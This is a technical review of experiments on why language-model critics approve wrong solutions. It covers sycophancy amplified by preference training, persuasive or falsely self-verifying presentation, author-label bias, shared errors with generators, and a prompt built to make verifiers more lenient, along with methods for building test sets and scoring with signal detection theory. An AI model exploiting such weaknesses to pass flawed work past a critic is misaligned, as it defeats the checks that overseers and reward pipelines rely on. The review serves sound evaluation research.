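# Experiments that separate the causes of false acceptance by language-model critics

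## False acceptance by critics and the explanations that compete

A critic is a language model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. The generator is the model that wrote the solution, and it may be the same model as the critic. Companies use critics to review code and moderate content, and researchers use them to grade mathematical proofs and to supply the reward when they train other models. They use critics because models write far more than people have time to check.

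A critic makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong solution, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Many studies have found that false acceptance is common, and it could have several quite different causes. Experiments try to separate these causes by changing one while holding the others fixed.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles written as stories from working life, gives a simple example of false acceptance. One puzzle includes a rule of the form "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled". The generator, QwQ-32B, had established Operational in its first step, and the puzzle gave Dispensers as a fact. In its second step, the generator concluded Controlled from those two alone without citing the rule, and the conclusion does not follow without it. A pipeline built around Prover9, an automated theorem prover, rejected the step, but the language models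 that judged the same step directly marked it valid.

A lenient human marker might also have accepted the argument. The puzzle included the rule that the argument left out, so the conclusion was true even though the argument was incomplete. Accepting it counts as an error here because the benchmark requires each step to cite everything it needs. Anyone who measures false acceptance has to set such a standard first, or critics and experimenters will judge by different rules.

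With a standard in place, the two errors become rates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats a critic as a function V that takes a problem x and a solution y and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". In that notation:

- false acceptance rate = P(V(x, y) = 1 | y is wrong)
- false rejection rate = P(V(x, y) = 0 | y is correct)

Both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are necessary, since a critic that accepts everything never commits a false rejection. Together, researchers can use them to estimate the critic's sensitivity (how well it tells wrong solutions from correct ones) and its threshold (how far it leans towards one verdict).

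### Where a critic's habits could come from

Most critics are general-purpose models trained in several stages, and some of the explanations below attribute false acceptance to a particular stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. The resulting model, called the base checkpoint, can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model further on example conversations, from which it learns how an assistant answers a request.

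Preference training usually comes next. Human or machine raters choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward. The language model then trains to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result by training the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

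Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the generated code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a correct answer reached through flawed steps earns full reward. Models trained this way might therefore be more likely to accept reasoning with a missing rule, though this is a guess.

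### An asymmetry with exceptions

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a strong lean towards acceptance in critics judging answers to questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers, unchanged, in a new conversation without the reference answer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the critics accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong answers. False acceptance exceeded false rejection in 27 of the 30. In an analysis of individual verdicts, the adjusted odds of a critic's error were 56.2 times higher when the candidate answer was wrong than when it was right (95% confidence interval 51.1 to 61.9).

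That last figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread as a ratio of error rates. The averages in the paper's main results imply a false rejection rate of roughly 16%, so these critics erred between four and five times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. They also performed poorly overall, with a balanced accuracy between 52% and 60% on the five datasets, where random guessing would get 50%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Much of the gap between the two error rates comes from critics that accepted most answers.

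The pattern also appears outside medicine and in larger models. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. Even the best critics recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

In code review, false rejection can be more common than false acceptance. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, paired a correct implementation of each with a buggy one, and asked five models whether the code met the stated requirement. On the two larger benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, every model under every prompt rejected correct code more often than it accepted buggy code. The rate of false rejection depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it had only to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also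 had to give an explanation, and 73.2% when it had to provide a repair as well. It accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs under the first prompt and none under the other two.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons the models gave for these rejections. In 48.2%, the critic claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the task never stated. Some of the rejections may have been right, since Gupta and Joshi report an earlier finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are faulty, but that is too few to account for 73%.

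These studies differ too much to show which one describes critics in general. The medical critics judged their own natural mistakes about pictures, while the code reviewers judged other people's programs, most of which contained deliberately inserted faults, and some of their prompts mentioned repairs. A survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi found the same disagreement within mathematics. One language-model verifier wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while another model, built to score mathematical answers, had rates of 2.0% and 39.2%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. So an explanation of false acceptance should also help explain why false rejection is sometimes more common.

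### Five explanations

**Agreeableness learned in preference training.** Suppose raters tend to prefer answers that go along with what the user believes. The reward then favours agreement, and training pushes the model towards it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out formally. In the idealized case, a model trained to maximize a reward r without straying too far from its starting point ends up with

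π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β measures how hard the training pushes. Agreement with a false belief becomes more frequent exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, agreeing goes together with a high value of exp(βr). Under weak pressure this comes down to a simple comparison: on average, do answers that agree earn more reward than answers that correct?

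The size of the effect depends on how unsure the starting model was. If every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting one, and β = 1, a model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. Most of the false acceptances that agreeableness adds therefore occur where the critic does not know the answer, which will make its effect hard to separate from inability.

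However, Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a stance that the user has stated or implied. A critic that receives a solution and a neutral request to check it has no stance to agree with, unless submitting a solution implies a hope that it is right. The agreeableness explanation depends on that implication, which seems plausible when a user writes "here is my proof" but is much less obvious for an anonymous solution in an automated pipeline.

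**Persuasive presentation.** A solution's presentation is everything about it that can change while its content stays the same, such as tone, length, polish and claims of having checked. In one test item from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is good on budget, food and service, and the assistant recommends one that is too expensive. In the most elaborate version, the recommendation comes with eight numbered steps, one of which falsely states that the assistant re-examined the evidence on budget and confirmed the choice. A critic might believe that statement and not check the budget itself.

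A longer explanation might persuade a critic to accept a recommendation, or it might make rejection more likely by adding claims that the critic has to check. A critic could then reject a sound recommendation because it could not confirm every step. Chen and colleagues described both possibilities before running their test, and in their data longer explanations moved critics towards rejection. The persuasiveness of longer explanations is therefore part of the hypothesis, and experimenters should not assume it when choosing what to measure.

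**Cues about the author.** A critic may give a solution more credit than the text deserves if a label names a strong model, or the critic itself, as the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten judges tested gave higher scores under a label naming themselves than under a label naming another model. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied fact-checking models that could see the job of the person who posted a claim. It found that the base model was more lenient toward posters of lower status, and that later training mostly removed this leniency.

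This explanation differs from the others because it depends on the authorship label, not on who actually wrote the text. A false label should therefore have the same effect as a true one. Style complicates this, since a critic might recognise a familiar way of writing without a label.

**Errors or reasoning habits shared with the generator.** Many critics check a solution by solving the problem again, openly or in effect, and comparing the results. If the critic makes the same mistake as the generator, the answers match and it accepts the wrong one. This explanation doesn't involve sycophancy or deference to the author. Jin and colleagues found that when their models solved a question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

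Two models with similar training may also skip the same kind of step because both treat it as obvious, as might have happened with the missing rule in the logic puzzle. The overlap can extend beyond one model, and even beyond one family, meaning a line of models from one developer that share data or methods. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up only of Qwen3 models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. They did so in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected. The paper also notes that in some of these cases the judges may have been right and the human label wrong.

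**Too little capability to find the flaw.** Some flaws are hard to see. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted subtle errors in correct proofs of competition problems, so most of each text still read like a good proof. None of the models it evaluated matched the expert grades as closely as two experts matched each other. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked at natural errors in difficult proofs and found that weaker critics marked nearly every step correct.

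But why would a critic that cannot tell right from wrong accept? It could as well reject everything, or guess. Inability explains low sensitivity and by itself is silent about direction. The missing piece is probably the way checking works: the critic searches for a flaw and accepts if the search comes up empty. Let d be the chance that it finds a real flaw and h the chance that it imagines one that is not there. If the two are independent, then

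- false acceptance rate = (1 − d)(1 − h)
- false rejection rate = h

A critic with d = 0.3 and h = 0.05 accepts about 67% of wrong solutions and rejects 5% of correct ones. If h rises to 0.6 and d stays the same, the critic accepts only 28% of wrong solutions but rejects 60% of correct ones, and it is no better at finding real flaws. This toy model fits both the medical critics and the code reviewers better than inability alone does, and it shows why a drop in false acceptance is poor evidence of a better critic.

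### Accepting as a sensible default

All five explanations treat leniency as a defect. There is a rival reading on which it is reasonable. Suppose a critic expects a share π of solutions to be wrong, and weighs what it sees in a solution against that expectation. To keep its expected cost as low as possible, it should reject only if

P(what it sees | wrong) / P(what it sees | correct) > [(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false rejection / cost of a false acceptance].

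If false acceptance and false rejection are equally bad and half the solutions are wrong, the right-hand side is 1, so any evidence that on balance suggests a solution is wrong is enough to reject it. If only 5% are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, and a doubtful step that would justify rejection in the first case falls far short of the threshold.

Real verification tasks can have an even more uneven mix of correct and incorrect items. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of critics that look for fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of entries are fabricated, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent critic tested are correct. Reluctance to reject is reasonable in such a setting. But if a critic that behaves this way is tested where half the solutions are wrong, as in the paired code benchmarks, and isn't told so, it will appear too ready to accept wrong solutions, even though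 only the mix of solutions has changed.

Nobody knows how far language models acquire this kind of expectation in training, but the prompt can supply one. Chen and colleagues told their critics that the assistant was sometimes wrong. A request for a repair, as in the longest code-review prompt, may also hint that something needs repairing. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) includes a prompt designed to induce leniency. It told the critic that such solutions very rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for false alarms than for misses. The first claim lowers π and the second raises the penalty for a false rejection, so if the critic's verdicts shift under this prompt, we cannot tell which claim caused the shift.

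### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the change in the false acceptance rate that each explanation predicts, assuming that it is the only cause and that the experimenter changes only the factor named at the top of the column.

| Explanation | Preference training added | Same error, more polished and confident text | Author label changed, same text | Generator from the critic's own family, author hidden | More capable critic |
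|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agreeableness | Rises, and false rejection falls | Rises only if the text conveys a hope of approval | Rises if the label names the user | No change | Falls where the critic becomes sure of the answer |
| Persuasive presentation | No fixed prediction | Rises if polish reassures, falls if it arouses suspicion | No change | No change | No fixed prediction |
| Author cues | No fixed prediction | No change | Follows the label, even a false one | No change, unless the critic recognises the style | No fixed prediction |
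| Shared errors or habits | No change | No change | No change | Rises | Falls only if the critic stops making the same error |
| Too little capability | Changes only if training alters skill | No change, unless added length hides the flaw | No change | No change for equally hard errors | Falls, with no rise in false rejection |
| Accepting by default | Moves if training alters the expected share of errors | Rises if polish usually goes with correctness | Rises if the label names a reliable author | No change | Falls as evidence outweighs expectation |

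Agreeableness and the default to accept are the hardest two explanations to distinguish. Both bias the critic towards acceptance without reducing its sensitivity, and preference training could plausibly strengthen either one. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that training would therefore show the bias but not which of the two caused it. Telling the critic truthfully how many of the solutions are wrong should help, because a sensible default should adjust to that number, while there is no particular reason to expect agreeableness to change.

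The effect of an author label is also hard to separate from the default. If solutions from a strong model are correct more often, it is reasonable for a critic to trust them more, and a higher acceptance rate under that label does not prove favouritism. The critic is biased if it trusts the author more than the author's record justifies, so the experimenter needs to know that record.

A critic may accept mistakes from its own model family more often because it makes the same mistakes or because it recognises the author. Hiding the author's name leaves the style intact, so the solution would also need to be rewritten in neutral prose. The generator's capability can produce the same pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, so a critic from a strong family may accept its family's errors for that reason alone. Having critics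 from several families judge the same wrong solutions controls for differences in how hard the errors are to detect.

The presentation and capability explanations overlap when polish makes a solution longer, because the critic may miss the flaw only because it has more text to search, not because the polish persuaded it. Padding that makes no claims about correctness would raise false acceptance by the same amount if length is the cause, while short, confident claims of having checked the solution would do so if persuasion is the cause.

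## Building a test set and scoring the critic

An experiment on false acceptance needs solutions known for certain to be right or wrong, and a score that separates a critic's skill from its leniency. Mistakes in either affect every comparison that uses them, and some look just like the effects the experimenter hopes to find.

### Planted and natural errors

A test set can use planted errors, which the experimenter inserts into correct solutions, or natural errors, which a model made on its own.

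An experimenter who plants an error can have the critic judge the same text with and without it, so any difference between the two verdicts comes from the error or from chance. The experimenter also knows where the error is and can check whether the critic found it. The drawback is that no model was inclined to make the mistake. If a program changes 47 to 49 in the middle of a derivation, a critic that reworks the problem is unlikely to write 49 as well. Planted errors therefore reveal almost nothing about mistakes that a critic and a generator share, which can only be studied with natural errors.

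Natural errors are harder to label. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model's answers in which, of the answers marked wrong, 16.4% were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check failed. Suppose a critic accepts 20% of wrong solutions and 84% of correct ones. With the same rate of mislabeling, it would accept 0.836 × 20% + 0.164 × 84%, or about 30%, of the solutions marked wrong. Nearly half of those acceptances would be correct.

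Problem difficulty can also distort the critic's score. Models fail more often on hard problems, so a set of natural errors contains harder problems than a set of correct solutions, and a critic could score well just by rejecting solutions to problems that look hard. Sampling the generator many times on each problem and keeping one correct and one wrong solution per problem fixes this, but it excludes the problems that the generator always or never solves.

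Easy problems yield few natural errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both natural and deliberate errors to test critics that judge answers to questions about images. On 180 questions, the generator produced 96 wrong and 84 correct answers by itself. For another 70 easy questions, they had it write wrong answers on purpose. They also removed every question that GPT-5.4 failed, and later used GPT-5.4 as one of the 14 critics. This may make the test easier for GPT-5.4 than for the other critics, so it is safer to filter with a model that has no other role in the experiment.

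### Planting an error step by step

Each test case starts with a solution that is correct at every step, not just in its final answer. A proof checker or a program should confirm the steps where possible. Otherwise, two people should check the solution independently. If critics often reject the unedited solution, someone should check it again before counting those rejections as the critics' errors.

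Next, the experimenter changes one step and decides what happens to everything after it. For example, a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 20 pens. How many are left?

| Version | Text | What could give the flaw away |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 20 = 76; answer 76 | |
| Slip, answer intact | 12 × 8 = 94; 96 − 20 = 76; answer 76 | The false product, or the jump from 94 to 96 |
| Slip carried through | 12 × 8 = 94; 94 − 20 = 74; answer 74 | The false product, or a different answer when the critic solves the problem itself |
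| Only the answer changed | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 20 = 76; answer 74 | The mismatch between the last step and the answer, or a different answer when the critic solves the problem itself |

A critic that only compares final answers will accept the first slip but may catch the other two errors. One that only looks for contradictions within the text will miss the slip that is carried through the rest of the text. An experimenter who uses just one of these versions will learn about one way of checking and may wrongly assume the result applies to the others.

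The edited solution should match the original in length and style. Changing a single number preserves both. A language model asked to write a flawed version tends to make other changes too, so the same model should also rewrite the correct version without adding an error. Long solutions often repeat the answer or check the work near the end, and a correct value left there reveals the edit. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) built a detector that finds where the correct answer first appears in a solution, to rule out the possibility that weaker models were simply copying it. A similar search would find correct values left in the edited solutions.

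A simple classifier can then look for marks that the experimenter missed. If a program that sees only the words can tell edited solutions from originals without understanding the mathematics, a critic could too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* on questions about whether to use a tool. Their classifier did no better than chance on situations and tools it had not seen.

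The flaw must also be real. If no later step uses the changed number, the argument may be as good as before, and a changed inequality in a proof may still be true. To check this, a program can recompute the affected steps, or a reader who doesn't know which version contains the edit can try to find it. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty in their restaurant recommendations. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one of the user's requirements, on a recorded attribute such as the price tier, and the critic always had a review that exposed the violation. A miss therefore could not be due to missing information, but the test also cannot show how critics handle hidden flaws.

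Finally, the experimenter grades how subtle each error is by the size of the change, its position, or how often critics outside the experiment catch it. Grading with the critics under test is circular, because if the experimenter keeps only the errors those critics miss, their false acceptance rate will be high however good they are.

It also helps to take solutions from several generators. Their writing differs so much that a critic's score on one generator's solutions partly reflects how that generator writes. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, solutions by Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) and those by OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. They also measured how well weaker models could finish a problem from part of a stronger model's solution. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 generators, ranked eleventh on this measure, which partly predicted how well weak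 critics could check solutions in mathematics and logic.

### An audit with 720 solutions

Researchers often measure a model's mathematical ability by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the correct answer, whether by sound reasoning or a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if a critic also approves its chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. The accuracy of CoT-Pass@k therefore depends on how well the critic judges that reasoning.

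Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the critic with planted errors. They took correctly answered solutions by two Qwen3.5 models on five sets of mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and drew 72 for each combination of model and problem set, or 720 in all. From each solution a program made four damaged copies:

- one number in the middle changed, with the final answer still correct
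- the last quarter of the reasoning deleted, with the correct answer put back at the end
- only the final answer changed
- the correct answer replaced by the same wrong number everywhere it appeared

The wrong numbers were near misses, such as a value off by one or two or with two digits swapped. Three critics each judged all 3,600 texts three times, and each critic's majority verdict counted. The instructions strongly emphasized the reasoning and listed calculation errors among the faults to look for. The table gives the percentage of solutions each critic accepted. R1-distill, a model with 8 billion parameters, was the original critic for CoT-Pass@k.

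| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| Number in the middle changed | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter deleted | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

V4-Flash rejected 7% of the solutions with a number changed in the middle, the same share as for unedited solutions. In effect, it detected none of these errors, and neither did the other two critics. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points, even though it left a visible break in the text. When the final answer was wrong, V4-Flash rejected 82% of the solutions, Qwen3.6 66%, and R1-distill only 29%.

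The last two rows are the most informative about how the critics work. A solution with the wrong answer throughout contains more false statements than one with only a wrong final answer, so a critic that checks the steps should reject it at least as often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often, which suggests that they largely check whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. R1-distill accepted it less often, but it accepted most solutions of both kinds. V4-Flash must also check something besides agreement, since it still rejected three quarters of the solutions with the wrong answer throughout. It may have solved the problems itself, or detected that the steps do not produce the stated answer.

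The distance between the wrong number and the right one affected acceptance only for these consistent errors. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of them when the wrong answer was within 1% of the correct one and 26% when it was more than twice as large. For solutions with the changed number in the middle, all three critics accepted at least 86%, whatever the size of the change.

The zero detection rate is hard to interpret. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the number that the program had changed, and the solutions were long, with median lengths of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets. A critic could have missed the change, or noticed it and dismissed it as a typing error. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which of these two failures occurred.

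The audit also suggests that voting may not fix false acceptance. The paper that introduced CoT-Pass@k argues that if a critic wrongly accepts with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then n unanimous votes wrongly accept with probability pⁿ. V4-Flash accepted 47.2% of the solutions with a wrong final answer at least once in three attempts. If the attempts were independent and every such solution were equally likely to be accepted, p would be about 0.19 and all three votes would accept only 0.7% of them. The actual figure was 6.4%, so the critic tended to repeat its mistakes on the same solutions. Among solutions with a number changed in the middle, all three votes accepted 90.1%. Experimenters should therefore treat the solution as the unit of analysis and not count repeated verdicts on it as independent evidence.

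The experimenter also needs a rule for scoring missing verdicts. R1-distill gave no verdict in 16.5% of its judgments. When a missing verdict counted as a rejection and acceptance had to be unanimous, R1-distill accepted only 36% of the unedited solutions. This low rate would look like severity if the experimenter didn't record missing verdicts separately.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. If π is the share of wrong solutions in the test, then

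accuracy = (1 − π)(1 − false rejection rate) + π(1 − false acceptance rate).

A critic that accepts everything has an accuracy of 95% when 5% of the solutions are wrong and 50% when half are. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of wrong solutions, but models that behave in opposite ways can still get nearly the same score. Dong and colleagues give an example from a test of whether a model knows when to call a tool, in which Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

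Accuracy can also barely change while both error rates change a lot. When Cai and colleagues attached plausible explanations to the answers in the image test, the critics' average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The critics also accepted many correct answers they had previously rejected, which offset most of the lost accuracy. One critic, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it caught fewer errors.

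Changing the prompt can also reduce the share of a critic's errors that are lenient, with little change in accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy was 96.6% with a basic prompt and 96.0% with a long, detailed one, but the share of errors that were lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%.

Counting the errors of each kind does not reliably show whether a critic is biased towards accepting, because the counts depend on the mix of correct and wrong solutions in the test set. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors of its three best critics were false acceptances, and describes this as consistent with a bias towards accepting by default. But a critic that accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones has no bias either way, and if 60% of the solutions are wrong, 60% of its errors will still be false acceptances.

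The overall acceptance rate also can't replace the two error rates, because it depends on how often the generator is right as well as on the critic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a critic that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This critic will accept 48% of the answers from a generator that is right 30% of the time, and 84% of the answers from one that is right 90% of the time.

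### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates a critic's skill from its leniency. Suppose the critic has an internal score for how correct each solution seems. The scores for correct solutions form one bell curve, and the scores for wrong solutions form an overlapping curve with a lower average. The critic accepts a solution when its score exceeds a threshold.

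Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

- d′ = z(correct accepted) − z(wrong accepted)
- c = −½[z(correct accepted) + z(wrong accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A critic that cannot tell right from wrong has d′ = 0. With "accept" as the positive response, a negative c means the critic leans towards accepting.

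The language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones makes a good example. Those rates come from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Gupta and Joshi quote them in their survey and credit them to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a paper on correcting for verifier errors during training. The verifier accepted 83.8% of correct answers, so

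- d′ = z(0.838) − z(0.336) = 0.986 + 0.423 ≈ 1.41
- c = −½(0.986 − 0.423) ≈ −0.28

With the same sensitivity but no bias toward accepting answers, the critic would have accepted 24% of wrong answers and rejected 24% of correct ones. Leniency therefore accounts for about 10 points of its 33.6% false acceptance rate, and its limited ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones accounts for the rest.

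The survey's counterexample, AceMath-7B-RM, comes from a different study. Its false-acceptance rate of 2.0% and false-rejection rate of 39.2% give d′ ≈ 2.33 and c ≈ +0.89, so it looks both stricter and much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the wrong answers in that study were synthetic corruptions, which may have been easier to spot.

In the audit, V4-Flash's sensitivity depended on where the error was. For the same 720 originals, its acceptance rates give d′ ≈ 2.4 when only the final answer was wrong and d′ ≈ 0 when the error was in the middle. Because d′ measures sensitivity to a particular set of errors, comparing it between critics makes sense only if they judged the same errors.

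Papers also differ in which response they count as positive. Chen and colleagues chose "reject". This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in their paper means a lean towards rejecting.

A critic's lean toward accepting or rejecting solutions can also come from the answer word. A critic that tends to answer "No" will look strict when the question is "Is this solution correct?" and lenient when it is "Does this solution contain an error?" Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to separate this tendency from the critic's underlying threshold. If the tendency shifts the measured threshold by equal amounts in opposite directions under the two wordings, averaging the two measurements cancels it. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four owed most of their apparent caution to a tendency to answer "No", while the other twelve were still cautious after the correction.

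### When the two formulas are not enough

In the same MATH-500 results, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Since z(0) is minus infinity, d′ has no finite value. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total before calculating each rate. This would give the checker a d′ of about 3.8 with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, but about 4.5 with 1,000 of each, although the observed rates are identical. When rates are near 0 or 100%, experimenters should report the raw counts and preferably find errors that are harder to detect.

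A less obvious problem is that both formulas assume the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are, plotting z(correct accepted) against z(wrong accepted) for a range of thresholds gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence, and reports slopes of 0.52 to 0.63 for the two instruction-tuned models and 0.77 to 0.87 for the base model. Critics that judge someone else's solutions may have different slopes, but there is no reason to assume they are 1.

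Suppose a critic's line is z(correct accepted) = 1 + 0.6 × z(wrong accepted). At a strict threshold it accepts 5% of wrong solutions and 51% of correct ones, so d′ = 1.66. At a lenient threshold it accepts 60% of wrong solutions and 88% of correct ones, so d′ = 0.90. The critic's sensitivity appears to have almost halved, although only the threshold has changed. The risk of mistaking a threshold change for a sensitivity change is especially large when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned successor, because the slope may have changed too.

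If the slope is s, the following measure corrects for it:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(correct accepted) − s × z(wrong accepted)].

This critic's d_a is 1.21 at both thresholds. Cacioli writes the formula with s on the other term, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio of the spreads.

Estimating the slope requires more than one threshold, and confidence ratings provide several. The critics in the image test chose between "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". An experimenter can count only the last answer as acceptance, then the last two, then the last three, and calculate both acceptance rates each time to get three points on the line.

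With open models, the probability of the word "Yes" gives a finer scale. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), critics accepted 62–87% of answers at the default cut-off, and reducing acceptance to 35% required cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998. Most of the useful differences were so close to 1 that coarse rounding would erase them.

Asking one critic to be strict had little effect. When told to answer "Yes" only if it was certain that the answer was fully correct, it rejected 10.4% of one model's correct answers, up from 8.9%, and 12.6% of another's, up from 11.2%. An experimenter who tries to move a critic's threshold with a prompt therefore has to measure whether it moved.

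### Rejecting for the right reason

A critic can reject a wrong solution because it reports a flaw that isn't there. In the toy model of a critic that searches for flaws, a critic that finds 30% of real flaws and reports a nonexistent flaw in 60% of solutions rejects 72% of wrong solutions. One that finds 70% of real flaws and reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of solutions rejects 71.5%. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check the reasons they give or their verdicts on correct solutions.

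Chen and colleagues recorded their critics' reasons for rejecting recommendations. The critics rejected more than 99% of wrong recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had actually broken, which shows that the critics had found the errors. The rejection rate alone would not have shown this, because some of the critics also rejected many sound recommendations and might just have been overly suspicious.

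To score a critic's reasons fairly, the experimenter writes down before the test where each planted flaw is, what is wrong there, and what counts as identifying it. An objection to a false statement that follows from the flaw should probably count. The person or model scoring the reasons should not know which condition a verdict came from. When a critic objects to something other than the planted flaw, someone should read the objection, because the supposedly correct original may have contained another flaw.

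A critic's ability to detect errors is best scored separately from its ability to locate them. Taşaltı and colleagues cite an experiment by Mittal and Arike (2026) in which critics were much better at telling that a solution was wrong than at finding the error. When errors occur naturally, the answer key is uncertain because a solution may have several flaws and the labels may be wrong. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of human judgments on individual steps, about 20% of the labels are faulty, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

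### Telling the critic how many solutions are wrong

A negative c shows that a critic leans towards accepting, but not why. Researchers sometimes infer a cause from this lean alone. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models given a simple prompt labelled most texts in one group of datasets as truthful, whatever the writer's intent. The paper took this as support for the idea that training for helpfulness makes models poor at detecting deception.

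People lean the same way without any such training. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises research in which people tend to judge statements as truthful and become suspicious only after a strong trigger, such as a warning from a third party. Context can also make a critic more lenient, even when there is nobody new to please. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, critics that had already done the kind of repair they were about to judge rejected up to 11.5 points fewer correct solutions, but did not get detectably better at telling right from wrong.

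Accepting by default remains a serious rival to agreeableness, and signal detection theory puts a number on it. If both errors are equally costly and the critic expects a share π of solutions to be wrong, the threshold that minimises its errors is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[π / (1 − π)].

For the MATH-500 verifier, with d′ = 1.41, the observed c of −0.28 is the best possible threshold if 40% of answers are wrong. A slightly high prior that the generator's answers are correct would therefore explain all of the verifier's bias toward accepting.

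The experimenter can test this reading by telling the critic what share of the solutions is wrong. For a critic with d′ = 1.41 that uses the number perfectly, the predictions are:

| Stated share of wrong solutions | Best threshold c | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.98 | 61% | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 80% | +0.98 | 5% | 61% |

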